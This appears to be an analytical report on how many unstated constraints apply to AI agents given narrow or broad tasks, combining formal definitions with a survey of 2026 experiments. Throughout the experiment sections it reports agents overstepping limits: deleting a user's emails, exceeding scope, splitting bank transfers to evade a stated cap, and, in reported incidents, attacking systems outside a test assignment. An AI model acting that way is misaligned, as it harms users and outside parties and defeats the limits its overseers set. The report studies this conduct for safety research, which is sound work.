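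Logicians met a similar problem when they tried to describe the effects of actions to a machine. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a program that has rules for what painting and moving do to an object. It can't conclude that a moved object keeps its colour until someone adds that moving doesn't change colours, and that painting doesn't change positions. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* statements, so 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000. In ordinary language, one sentence can say the same thing by stating that a property stays the same unless there is a reason for it to change.

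The length of the shortest full description, which is the algorithmic complexity that Yudkowsky's essay is about, depends less on such choices. Yudkowsky argues that the shortest computer program that could produce all of a person's judgements is finite but long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another. For example, an AI whose only goal was happiness might give people a little more freedom to make them happier, but it would drop freedom once it found a more effective method.

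Arbital also gives a hypothetical example in which someone explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each correction adds a fact that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier corrections.

This complexity is a property of the people making requests, so it is the same whether they ask for soup meat or a cure for cancer. By this measure, narrow requests leave as much unstated as broad ones, but only because the measure doesn't depend on what is requested.

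Describing the limits on one particular task is a different matter. The shortest description can't be longer than full descriptions of the principal's values and of the situation combined, plus a fixed amount for a program that uses them to work out which plans the principal would forbid. It can be far shorter, as the three file names show. A broader task may need a longer description, but only up to that maximum. In the strawberry case, Kosoy and Bensinger disagreed, roughly, about how far below the maximum a small task falls.

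A description can be shorter still if the listener already knows most of it. Some people argue that a language model has read so much about what people want that users can refer to those wants in ordinary words. This is consistent with Arbital's thesis, which covers only values that programmers write out in full, not indirect methods such as an AI that asks people about ambiguous cases. But being able to refer to the constraints briefly doesn't make the agent respect them, just as learning to predict the economy doesn't make an AI want a particular economic state (an example from *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*).

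### A formal definition of a live constraint

For someone writing instructions, the most useful number is how many norms the agent could break while pursuing the objective. The definition below and the three results derived from it are original to this report.

As before, *A* is the set of plans that the agent can carry out, each of them a sequence of steps. The earlier *L*(*A*) left out the objective, so let *G* be the set of plans that meet it, and let *K* be the list of the principal's unstated constraints. A constraint is live if at least one plan that belongs to both *A* and *G* breaks it:

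*L*(*A*, *G*) = {*k* in *K* : some plan in both *A* and *G* breaks *k*}

A different objective changes *G*, and a new person with norms of their own can lengthen *K*. The definition leaves out failed attempts, so if the agent can't meet the objective, no constraint is live, even though the agent may do a lot of damage while trying. It also leaves out likelihood, so a constraint is live even if the agent would break it only once in a million runs.

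*Result 1. If plans may contain steps that the objective doesn't need, almost every constraint that the agent can break is live, whatever the objective.* The agent can take any plan that meets the objective and add steps that break the constraint. For example, an agent told to free 10 GB on a laptop could free the space and then email the owner's diary to her colleagues, which breaks a constraint unrelated to disk space.

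The exceptions are constraints that the agent can't break without also failing at the task. Deleting the operating system achieves the narrow objective of freeing 10 GB but not the broad one of keeping the laptop running well for a year, so "leave the operating system alone" can be live for only the narrow objective. Apart from such cases, whether a constraint is live depends on the agent's abilities and not on its objective.

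An agent could plausibly take a needless step like emailing a diary, although one could object that it would then no longer be pursuing the objective. In the example of Emily's inbox, she asked only for suggestions, and the agent deleted some of her emails anyway.

### Plans without needless steps

Research on automated planning offers a precise way to exclude such steps. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, call a plan *perfectly justified* if it reaches its goal and removing any step or group of steps would make it fail. If the water in the kettle is already hot, for example, a plan for making tea doesn't need the step "boil water".

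Testing the steps one at a time can miss unnecessary ones. Suppose someone who wants hot water fills a cup, empties it, fills it again and puts it in the microwave. They can't skip only the emptying, because a full cup can't be filled again, and they can't skip only the second filling, because the cup would go into the microwave empty. But they can skip both and still get hot water. Similarly, an agent could uninstall a program on a laptop and then reinstall it.

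One plan can also contain several perfectly justified plans. Someone who wants a cup of hot water might boil cold water in a kettle, pour it into a cup and then microwave the cup. They could skip either the boiling or the microwaving, which leaves two different plans. Both matter for live constraints, because an agent might follow either.

*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025) still uses this definition, and notes that modern planning programs can produce plans with redundant actions. According to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), deciding whether a plan is perfectly justified is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for all plans as they get longer. Fink and Yang's quicker, approximate test removes one step, then every step that no longer works without it, and checks whether the rest still reaches the goal.

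*Result 2. If only perfectly justified plans (those with no needless steps) count, new actions can add live constraints but never remove any. An easier objective can remove some.* Whether a plan has a needless step depends only on the objective and the plan's own steps. A new tool changes neither, so every plan that counted before still counts, and the constraints those plans break are still live.

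To see the effect of an easier objective, suppose the owner has a 12 GB photo archive and would insist that the agent leave at least 5 GB of it. An agent told to free 10 GB could do so entirely by deleting photos, which would leave 2 GB and break the constraint. An agent told to free 1 GB can't break it without deleting photos needlessly, because almost 11 GB would remain once it had freed enough space.

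This assumes that the agent deletes the photos one by one. If a single command deleted the whole archive, the plan would fail without that command, so the constraint would be live even for an agent told to free 1 GB. Ji and colleagues address this in their tests by recording an overstep whenever an action exceeds the minimal scope required, even if the agent aimed an over-broad command at the right object. They also avoid counting constraints by specifying which objects the agent should change in each task and treating everything else as off limits.

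An easier objective can also add live constraints. Suppose the agent can delete only two things, a 10 GB film and a 1 GB recording. To free 10 GB, it has to delete the film, and deleting the recording too would be needless. To free 1 GB, it could delete either, so a constraint that protects the recording becomes live. Freeing 1 GB is less ambitious but also more permissive, since every plan that frees 10 GB also frees 1 GB. That permissiveness added the constraint on the recording, even though lower ambition removed the one on the photo archive. So a broader objective doesn't always have more live constraints, even when the agent takes no needless steps.

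A stricter approach would count only the best plans. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) come close to this in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. In their example, a user asks a household robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and, in some cases, moving one of two boxes. The robot doesn't know which of these changes the user would mind.

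A feature of the house is *relevant* if the robot's best plan would change it under at least one set of permissions. The carpet, the door and the two boxes are relevant, but a third box and another door aren't, because the best plan leaves them alone whatever the user permits. To find the relevant features, the program works out the best plan with everything permitted and notes what that plan changes. It then forbids those changes in different combinations and looks for the best remaining plan each time, until no new features turn up. In tests on simulated grids, the relevant features could be considerably fewer than those the robot was unsure about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) develops a related method, in which the agent asks about as few side effects as it can to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

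If only the best plans count, new actions can remove live constraints. With a remote control for the switch, the robot would have no reason to touch the carpet, the door or the boxes, so it would have nothing to ask about. The first half of Result 2 therefore holds only if plans other than the best count too. They should count for current agents, because an agent that finds a workable plan often has no guarantee that it is the best one. A robot on a roundabout route might well move the third box, and every step could still be necessary for that route to work.

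*Result 3. If the principal dictates every step, only the constraints that those steps break are live.* This is because only one plan is then acceptable. If the owner says "delete these three installers" and can download all three again, no constraint is live, however many other tools the agent has. If one of them is no longer available anywhere and the owner has overlooked this, one constraint is live. The result doesn't extend to a request such as "Get this report to Ana by noon", which sets a narrow goal but leaves the agent to choose the means.

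### One laptop and three sets of actions

A worked example shows how the objective and the available actions combine. The narrow objective is "free 10 GB on this laptop", and the broad one is "keep this laptop running well for a year". The agent has one of three sets of actions:

- (a) It can delete files in the Downloads folder.
- (b) It can also delete files anywhere, remove installed applications, and change settings, including by restarting the laptop.
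- (c) It can also use a drive that the owner shares with colleagues, and a payment card.

The owner has eight unstated constraints. Suppose Downloads holds more than 10 GB, and "running well" means running fast. The laptop slows down occasionally, and the agent can fix this each time by freeing space, switching off the security scans or restarting. The agent can't delete the operating system, which includes the scanner, and neither switching off the scanner nor restarting frees any space. Only perfectly justified plans count.

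| Constraint | A step that would break it | Live for "free 10 GB" | Live for "keep it running well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only copies | Delete the scan of a signed contract | From (a) | From (a) |
| Keep records the employer must retain | Delete last year's invoices | From (a) | From (a) |
| Leave programs in use | Uninstall a large design program | From (b) | From (b) |
| Leave backups | Delete the backups on the disk | From (b) | From (b) |
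| Keep private files off the shared drive | Move family photos there to make room | From (c) | From (c) |
| Spend nothing unasked | Buy online storage and move files to it | From (c) | From (c) |
| Leave security scans on | Switch them off to speed up the laptop | Never | From (b) |
| Do not restart during work | Restart while the owner is writing | Never | From (b) |

With the first set of actions, the agent can break only the two constraints on files that people save to Downloads, because the folder contains no backups or programs in use. The broad objective adds no constraints, because it only lets the agent delete the same files more often.

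The second set puts programs and backups at risk under both objectives, since removing either frees space. It also lets the agent switch off the scans and restart the laptop. An agent that only has to free 10 GB needs neither step, but one that has to keep the laptop fast might need either. The third set adds the same two constraints under both objectives, because the agent can free space by moving files to the shared drive or to storage it has bought.

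| Objective and plans that count | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free 10 GB", no needless steps | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| "Keep it running well for a year", no needless steps | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Either objective, with needless steps | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| "Delete these three installers" and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the available actions make more difference than the objective. Going from the first set of actions to the third adds four live constraints for the narrow objective and six for the broad one, while changing the objective adds at most two. The effect of each factor also depends on the other. A year-long objective gives the agent a reason to restart the laptop, but this matters only if the agent is able to restart it. If needless steps count, the difference between the objectives disappears, as Result 1 predicts.

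The counts depend on how the constraints are listed. If "keep only copies", "keep records" and "leave backups" counted as one norm against destroying what somebody will need, the counts would fall to 1, 2 and 4 for the narrow objective and 1, 4 and 6 for the broad one. If the owner used twelve programs and each had its own constraint, the counts for the second set would rise from 4 to 15 and from 6 to 17. If a colleague needed the free space on the shared drive, there would be another constraint in the last column, even though the objectives and tools stayed the same.

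Changing the list of constraints can even reverse which objective has more live constraints. Suppose that freeing 2 GB would keep the laptop fast all year, and that the owner has three 12 GB archives, of photos, music and films, and wants to keep at least 5 GB of each. These three constraints are live only for the narrow objective, because only an agent that has to free 10 GB might need to delete more than 7 GB of one archive. With the second set of actions, the narrow objective would then have seven live constraints and the broad one six. But no list could make a count fall from left to right in either of the first two rows, because that part of Result 2 holds for any set of constraints.

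Whoever draws up the list will also forget things. Arbital records Yudkowsky's advice to first list all the problems with an AI that acts entirely on its own judgement, and then check which of them become easier for an AI with limited tasks. People who start with the limited tasks may drop problems too early. The laptop's owner could likewise first list everything she would mind an agent doing with any tool, and then cross out what this agent can't do.

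### Which disagreements remain

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recommends moving past arguments over how to use a word, when nothing important depends on its use, to the substantive issues. He suggests banning the word and seeing whether the two sides can still state a disagreement. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything else when they describe Pluto without the word "planet".

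The same test works on the phrase "how many constraints" if each side restates its view without it. Those who think narrow requests leave just as much unsaid can say that people's values are equally complex whatever they ask for, and that any request omits endless background conditions. Those who think broad mandates leave more unsaid can say that an agent with a broad objective often has more ways to succeed that the principal would object to than an agent with a narrow objective and the same tools. Both claims can be true, so this part of the dispute is verbal. Part of the dispute over whether breadth or reachable actions matters more is also verbal, because the objective matters much less once the count includes constraints on steps the objective doesn't require.

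The choice of measure still matters in practice. Someone writing instructions needs the live norms, while someone building an agent that knows nothing about people has to worry about the length of the full description. A tester might prefer to know what share of the possible plans are forbidden. The same norm forbids 87.5% of plans when the agent may delete any combination of the twenty files in the folder, but 15% when it may delete only one.

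Other disagreements would remain whatever words were used. Kosoy and Bensinger disagreed about how hard it is to specify a small task safely. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether "avoid needless effects" is easier to specify than everything people value.

A definition also can't settle whether agents take needless steps. If they rarely do, someone who asks an agent to free 10 GB doesn't need to consider the security scans. If they often do, that person has to consider everything the agent's tools allow, even for the smallest request.

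## What experiments with AI agents show about each factor

Researchers have begun to measure how often agents overstep a request, mostly in tests from 2026. These tests measure violation rates, the share of runs in which an agent breaks a constraint. None of them counts unstated constraints, and a violation rate can rise while the number of constraints stays the same.

An agent may break constraints in more of its runs because more constraints apply or because it is more likely to break each one, and the rate alone can make these two changes hard to tell apart. Suppose four constraints apply and the agent has a 5% chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. It will break at least one in 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of its runs. Doubling the number of constraints would raise that rate to 33.7%, and doubling the chance of breaking each of the original four would raise it to 34.4%.

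A violation also doesn't show that the agent was unaware of the constraint. Tang and colleagues collected 328 runs in which agents had taken a risky step, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. When they described each situation in general terms and asked whether the step was risky, every model recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. When they placed the same models at the point just before the risky step, the models continued safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and some agent had already failed each case, so current agents would probably do better on an ordinary sample. Adding safety guidelines to the instructions raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o continued safely from 9.1% to 53.6%.

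### Vague wording in an unchanged system

Ji and colleagues tested how the wording of a request affects whether an agent oversteps. They wrote 69 families of software-maintenance tasks, each based on a real incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. The tasks included deleting an old branch of a project's code and restarting a trial version of a service. Each family had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether the work was on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread (the task's "blast radius"). The agent's tools and the list of things it had to leave alone were the same in every version.

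Ji and colleagues tested three models in five combinations with the software that carries out their actions, and the agents worked without anyone approving those actions. Depending on the combination, the agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, either by changing the wrong object or by doing more than the task needed. These figures are presented in the abstract as shares of all runs, but the agents often took no action. In the detailed results, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

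The table shows how the wording affected the runs in which the agent acted. A run could count as having both a wrong target and an excessive scope.

| Feature of the wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from precise to vague | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action, from clear to vague | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
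| Blast radius, from contained to shared | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

The agents did by far the most damage when the target was vague. When a request used a phrase such as "the old one", they usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. A vague target isn't a broad objective in any of the three senses, so this result doesn't support the view that broad requests are more dangerous. Someone who asks an agent to delete "the old one" wants one particular object deleted, so the request isn't permissive.

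The things the agent had to leave alone also stayed the same as the target became vaguer. Yet among runs in which the agent acted, the share where it overstepped rose from about a third to more than nine in ten. A violation rate can therefore almost triple without any new constraints.

The weaker effect of vague intent is harder to interpret, because the vaguer versions also included hints that the agent was working on a live system.

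When the prompt named a unique target, the agents that Ji and colleagues tested still did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. This rate may not be typical of stronger models, because two of the three models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small.

The rates also depend on how readily a model acts. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of its runs and had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8% of all runs) and overstepping (46.3%). Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in roughly half of its runs and asked a question in about two out of five.

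### Missing goals and missing limits

Huang and colleagues compared gaps in the goal with gaps in the constraints. They tested 20 combinations of models and software on 48 tasks, giving each task with complete instructions and with six kinds of incomplete ones. Each combination attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Instructions | Runs that finished the task | Runs that respected the constraints |
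|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

On average, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points but left most runs compliant. Gaps in the constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1. These averages don't show that a vague goal is harmless or that only missing constraints matter.

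The test can't support that conclusion, because Huang and colleagues checked every run against the constraints of the fully specified task, so they would miss any constraint that a vaguer goal adds. In one task, the agent gets either complete instructions to count the lines in a file or vaguer ones to write a suitable summary of it. If the file held customers' addresses, the user would presumably want the summary to leave them out. A line count couldn't reveal the addresses, so the fully specified task doesn't need that constraint, and the evaluator doesn't check for it.

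Agents with unclear goals also did much less. An agent that stops early to ask what the user wants has fewer chances to break a constraint, which helps explain the high compliance. Even so, the share of runs that broke a constraint rose from 1.3% with complete instructions to 7.5% with a missing goal, although the instructions mostly still stated the constraints. Like the vague targets, an unclear goal made violations more likely without adding constraints.

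The agents almost always obeyed the constraints when the instructions stated them, but almost never inferred them otherwise. When the instructions omitted the constraints, no run both finished the task and complied. However, some of these constraints may have been impossible to guess. Huang and colleagues deliberately placed restricted tools among the useful ones. In a scheduling task, the instructions with vague constraints forbade clearly secret material but described the profile tools as resources for submitting the work, so a careful person might have used them too.

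Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, came closer to testing breadth. They took long office, coding and tool-use tasks and deleted one or two pieces of information from each, which produced 285 incomplete versions. Sometimes the shortened request still made sense as a wider task, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" became "Find me all users". They discarded such versions, which made up 18 of the 233 candidates from one set of office tasks, so the experiment didn't test the effect of widening a task.

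That made sense for testing whether agents ask for missing information, but a test of breadth needs these pairs. The search for all users could also return children, whose details the person might want the agent to treat differently, so the wider request could add a constraint.

Pu and colleagues scored whether the agents finished their tasks, not what else the agents changed. Claude Opus 4.5 solved each of 100 tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information, but only 47% of the versions with information missing. Pu and colleagues also noticed agents cutting corners and removing restrictions when reading through the runs, but didn't report how often.

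### Longer work and harder trying

An open-ended objective usually means longer work, and length itself can affect how often agents violate constraints. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares instructions to avoid something with instructions to do something. As the conversation grew longer, models broke a ban on bullet points more often but kept starting their replies with a required status label. The difference was significant in three of four models. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length.

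As the conversation went on, the agents became worse at following one of their existing constraints, but they received no new ones. Rules about formatting are trivial, but a model that stops following a written prohibition seems unlikely to do better with an unwritten one.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) looks for the point where agents start to fail by building families of tasks that need more and more steps. It measures failure at the task itself, so we can't tell from its results whether the longer versions also led to more side effects.

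An agent's persistence, its tendency to keep working until the task is complete, may matter more than how long it works. Developers build persistence into agents because it improves results on long tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested its effect on tasks that no agent could finish without breaking a documented constraint. Across four models, persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%.

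The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with everything, or expressed trust and let the agent proceed on its own. It fell to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the reason behind each action before allowing the next one.

This is close to the problem Soares described with the broomstick that keeps pouring water. The task had an end and the limit was in writing, but an agent determined to finish was much more likely to break the limit. Most everyday tasks don't force a choice between finishing and keeping within the limit, so agents should break limits less often in those tasks.

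Persistence also makes it harder to learn from experience what effect breadth has. People are likely to give their longest and most open-ended jobs to the most persistent agents. If those jobs go wrong more often, people may blame the broad mandate for failures that the agents' training caused.

### Small requests with hidden conditions

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested only simple requests. They ran 16 models on 205 scenarios in a simulated iPhone environment, and the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent three to five apps, settings or devices with two to four actions each, so it had at most about twenty actions. Every scenario had at least three conditions for success. A narrow request can therefore leave several constraints unstated even when the agent has few available actions.

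The 48.3% figure doesn't measure how common such requests are, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty. One language model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder, for example by adding a condition on timing or on the order of steps. This repeated until an attempt failed or the loop reached its limit. After human experts checked the scenarios, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those on which at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%.

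Suppose only 20 of 1,000 everyday requests contained a trap of this kind. A collection built this way would keep those 20 and drop the 980 that every model handled well. The filter also removes requests that every leading model fails. The collection contains no broad requests to use as a comparison.

On the same 205 scenarios, GPT-5 passed 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. The constraints were the same for all three models, so this is further evidence that a pass rate is a poor measure of the number of constraints.

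*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) looks for unrequested actions during ordinary programming tasks, such as tidying up files. It points out that if the prompt states what the agent may touch, the agent only has to check its actions against that statement, so the test doesn't measure whether it can work out the limits from the task.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of this field, reports that the test covered 500 scenarios in roughly 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the permitted scope and in 17.1% when it didn't.

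Huang and colleagues also found that agents follow stated limits. But in their test, agents that weren't told the constraints broke them in 95.3% of runs, more than five times as often as Claude Code did here. The two tests used different models, tasks and limits, and the difference in limits probably explains much of the gap. An agent tidying a folder can often guess what to leave alone, but an agent may have no way of knowing that a particular tool is forbidden. So agents don't break unstated constraints at a single rate, and we can learn little about which kind of request is more dangerous by comparing rates from two separate tests.

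### More tools and finer actions

In an early reinforcement learning experiment on the range of actions, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) trained programs on rewards that only approximated what the designers wanted, and varied the programs' capabilities. One program controlled some of the cars in a traffic simulator. In one version, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Larger models learned to hold their cars on the slip road so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the held cars stuck.

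Pan and colleagues varied the available actions by rounding each acceleration the model chose to the nearest multiple of a number ε, while keeping the model's size fixed. A smaller ε gave the model more accelerations to choose from, and so finer control. As control became finer, the reward the model was trained on stayed roughly constant, but its performance on the designers' real objective fell.

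This is weak support for the view that a wider choice of actions makes an incomplete objective more dangerous, because Pan and colleagues varied the actions in only one of their four environments. Finer control over acceleration also makes an existing action more precise rather than adding a new kind of action, as access to a payment card would. The damage grew even though the reward omitted the same things at every setting.

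Other kinds of added ability had mixed effects. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards with models of different sizes, and performance on the real objective got worse in five cases. In a video game where a program flies a plane up a river, larger models flew more skilfully and also did better on the real objective.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran a similar test with language models in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They asked two models to make bank transfers under a stated limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting a payment to get around that limit. Each model received the same prompts with and without a tool for making transfers.

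Without the tool, the models could only describe what they would do. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 replied that this exceeded the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 broke the rules, or tried to, in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. The figures for Mistral 7B were 0% and 76%.

The contrast is partly a result of the design, because neither rule applied until Yu and colleagues supplied the tool. The experiment shows that a model's refusal in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do with a tool. But both models are old, the constraints were stated, and the comparison was between having the tool and not having it, so the results are little help in deciding whether to give another tool to an agent that already has several.

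The abstract also overstates the difference. It reports that both models complied perfectly without the tool, but in the results Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of cases for two of the five kinds of prompt.

Requiring human approval may reduce violations. The review of *Overeager Coding Agents* reports substantially more unrequested actions in permissive products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI than in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. But these products differ in many other ways, so approval may not explain the whole difference.

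### Shared systems and outsiders

Ji and colleagues also compared different parts of a software operation. The agents exceeded the necessary scope in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure tasks and 59.8% of runs on tasks that controlled deployment and traffic. On the seven other kinds of system, such as code repositories and project boards, the rate ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to what each system lets an agent change. A project card is a single object, so a mistake with it stays small. A setting that routes traffic or silences alerts often affects many services, so an agent that edits it to fix one service can change how all the others behave.

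This is the strongest sign in these studies that the situation matters as well as the wording, but it comes from comparing different tasks. Moving a card on a project board and rolling back a faulty release differ in difficulty as well as reach. The test environments also differed, since Ji and colleagues ran lightweight tools such as git for real and imitated heavier services. They describe the infrastructure figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because there were few tasks, a number they give as seven in one place and three in another.

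Even a perfect comparison of these systems wouldn't separate reachable actions from affected parties, because a shared control system increases both.

The prompts about blast radius described the same operation as taking place on either a contained system or a shared one. The agents were hardly more careful when a prompt implied that others could suffer. They acted in 65.5% of runs on systems described as contained and 64.0% on those described as shared, and refused outright in 0.5% and 1.0%, respectively. Only the wording changed, and nobody else depended on the simulated system in either case, so the result can't show whether affecting more people brings more constraints.

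Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, whereas a large blast radius signals danger but doesn't point to a missing fact. If more affected people do bring more constraints, an agent of this kind may not notice the added constraints.

None of these studies changes who is affected while keeping the request and the tools the same. Some evidence comes from incidents during safety tests. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that several Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic. In September, The Next Web reported a UK AI Security Institute finding that an OpenAI model had attacked targets outside its assignment in an entirely simulated test.

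A test assignment is narrow compared with running a business, so these cases suggest that a limited task is not enough to keep an agent within bounds. But like the PocketOS deletion, they lack a comparison, so they don't show how the same agents would have behaved with a broader assignment, fewer tools or no one else they could affect.

### The missing experiment

To separate the factors, researchers would have to vary the objective, the tools and the affected parties independently. They would also have to count the constraints before any agent started work.

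Suppose a photographer at a nature magazine keeps 60,000 pictures on a drive. An experiment could test AI agents on one narrow objective and three that are each broad in a different sense.

| Objective | What the photographer asks for |
|---|---|
| Narrow | "Delete the duplicates from Saturday's heron pictures" |
| Permissive | "Free up some space on this drive" |
| Ambitious | "File all 60,000 pictures by species, place and date" |
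| Open-ended | "Keep this drive free of duplicates from now on" |

The agent could either manage only the files on the drive or also use the photographer's backup disk and change the computer's settings. These extra tools affect only the photographer. An email account would be a poor choice because it would add both actions and affected people. The drive could hold only the photographer's pictures or also those of six colleagues, with the same permissions either way. Combining four objectives, two sets of tools and two groups of people gives 16 settings.

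One group of judges would then look at all 16 settings and write a single list of the conditions that the photographer would insist on. They would use a single list because judges who saw only the open-ended request might split the same norm into more conditions than judges who saw only the narrow one. A second group would independently mark which conditions on the list are relevant in each setting. They would do this twice, with and without the assumption that the agent takes no needless steps, since the answer may depend on it.

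*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a simulated day in which an assistant's actions include 11 that the day's stated goals require and 7 that go beyond them. One of the seven is telephoning an airport without being asked, and another is reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The researchers classified the actions by the stated goals rather than by type. Spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that were required and some that went too far.

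*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) contains a rubric for judging an agent's actions that separates the core of the request from unavoidable side effects, expansions of scope and destructive shortcuts. The rubric also allows assumptions about details that no reasonable user would care about, and actions that permissive wording plausibly covers. Judges could use similar categories to decide whether a step was needless.

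The agents would receive the requests without the list of conditions. The researchers would record every change the agents made and note separately whether each condition was broken. With only one verdict for the whole run, they couldn't tell whether failures rose because there were more constraints or because each constraint was more likely to be broken. They would also have to keep settings in which every agent succeeded, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter excluded, and wider tasks like those Pu and colleagues discarded.

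The cost wouldn't be prohibitive. With 20 workplaces like the magazine, five models and three attempts at each setting, the experiment would need 4,800 runs, less than a quarter as many as Huang and colleagues carried out. The judging would be harder, because judges will overlook some conditions and may disagree about what a photographer would insist on. Judges who don't know which setting a run came from could review the agents' unexpected actions afterwards and put any missed conditions on a separate list. The photographers themselves could check the main list.

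The views lead to different predictions about how many live conditions the judges will mark. If breadth adds constraints by itself, they should mark more for at least one of the broader objectives, even when the agent can only manage files and the drive holds nobody else's pictures. If narrow requests leave as many constraints unstated as broad ones, the number should be about the same for all four objectives. If available actions matter most, the number should jump when the agent gains access to the backup disk. If affected parties matter most, it should jump when the colleagues' pictures are added. The factors could also reinforce one another, as they did in the laptop example.

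The counts might then not predict the agents' behaviour. Suppose the backup disk raised the number of live conditions from four to eight but also gave the agent a safe place to move pictures, cutting its chance of breaking each condition from 10% to 5%. The number of conditions would double, but the share of runs with at least one violation would fall slightly, from 34.4% to 33.7%.

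## Whether a broad objective can be given without broad powers

The experiment with the photographer's drive would pair every objective with the same sets of tools. In practice, people tend to give an agent more access when they give it a bigger job. If a broad objective always needs broad permissions, the breadth of a request predicts how many unstated constraints apply, even if the permissions add them. But if people can assign a broad objective with few permissions, they can protect themselves by limiting permissions, whatever the objective.

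A museum director might give an agent two separate jobs, correcting the Sunday opening hours on the website and raising the number of visitors. If the director hands over the website's administrator password for the first job, the agent could delete every page. If the agent may only read ticket sales and write proposals for the second, it can do very little damage. The narrow job would then have more unstated constraints that the agent could actually break. But it isn't obvious that an agent restricted to proposals would achieve much, or that a busy director would keep the restriction in place.

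### Access that fits the job

Under the *principle of least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for computer security in 1975, every program and user should have only the access their job requires. An agent correcting the opening hours would get an account that can edit only one page, so the director wouldn't have to worry about it changing the rest of the site.

The principle of least privilege rules out access an agent doesn't need, but a broad objective may still require broad access. If raising visitor numbers requires a budget, a mailing list and control of ticket prices, an agent with all three complies with the principle and still has many constraints to respect.

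In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI applies a similar idea to agents and compares it to least privilege. The assistant and the user must share a *scope of autonomy*, which defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money or data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. Every scope has an end time, after which the assistant does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates to must work within the same scope. Some activities, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, are forbidden unless the instructions explicitly authorise them.

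OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user had stated. If the payment system also blocks spending above $4,000, the assistant can't overspend even by mistake. OpenAI suggests recording scopes in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline, plus free text for other details. Limits in the free text would depend much more on the assistant complying with them.

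OpenAI also distinguishes goals that an assistant may consider from goals that it may act on. An assistant can suggest ways to approach a difficult colleague, but it must never message the colleague unprompted. It can consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets its rules, but it may not act directly on that aim unless someone explicitly tells it to. This goal is very broad, yet by itself it gives the assistant no powers. The existence of these rules doesn't show that models follow them.

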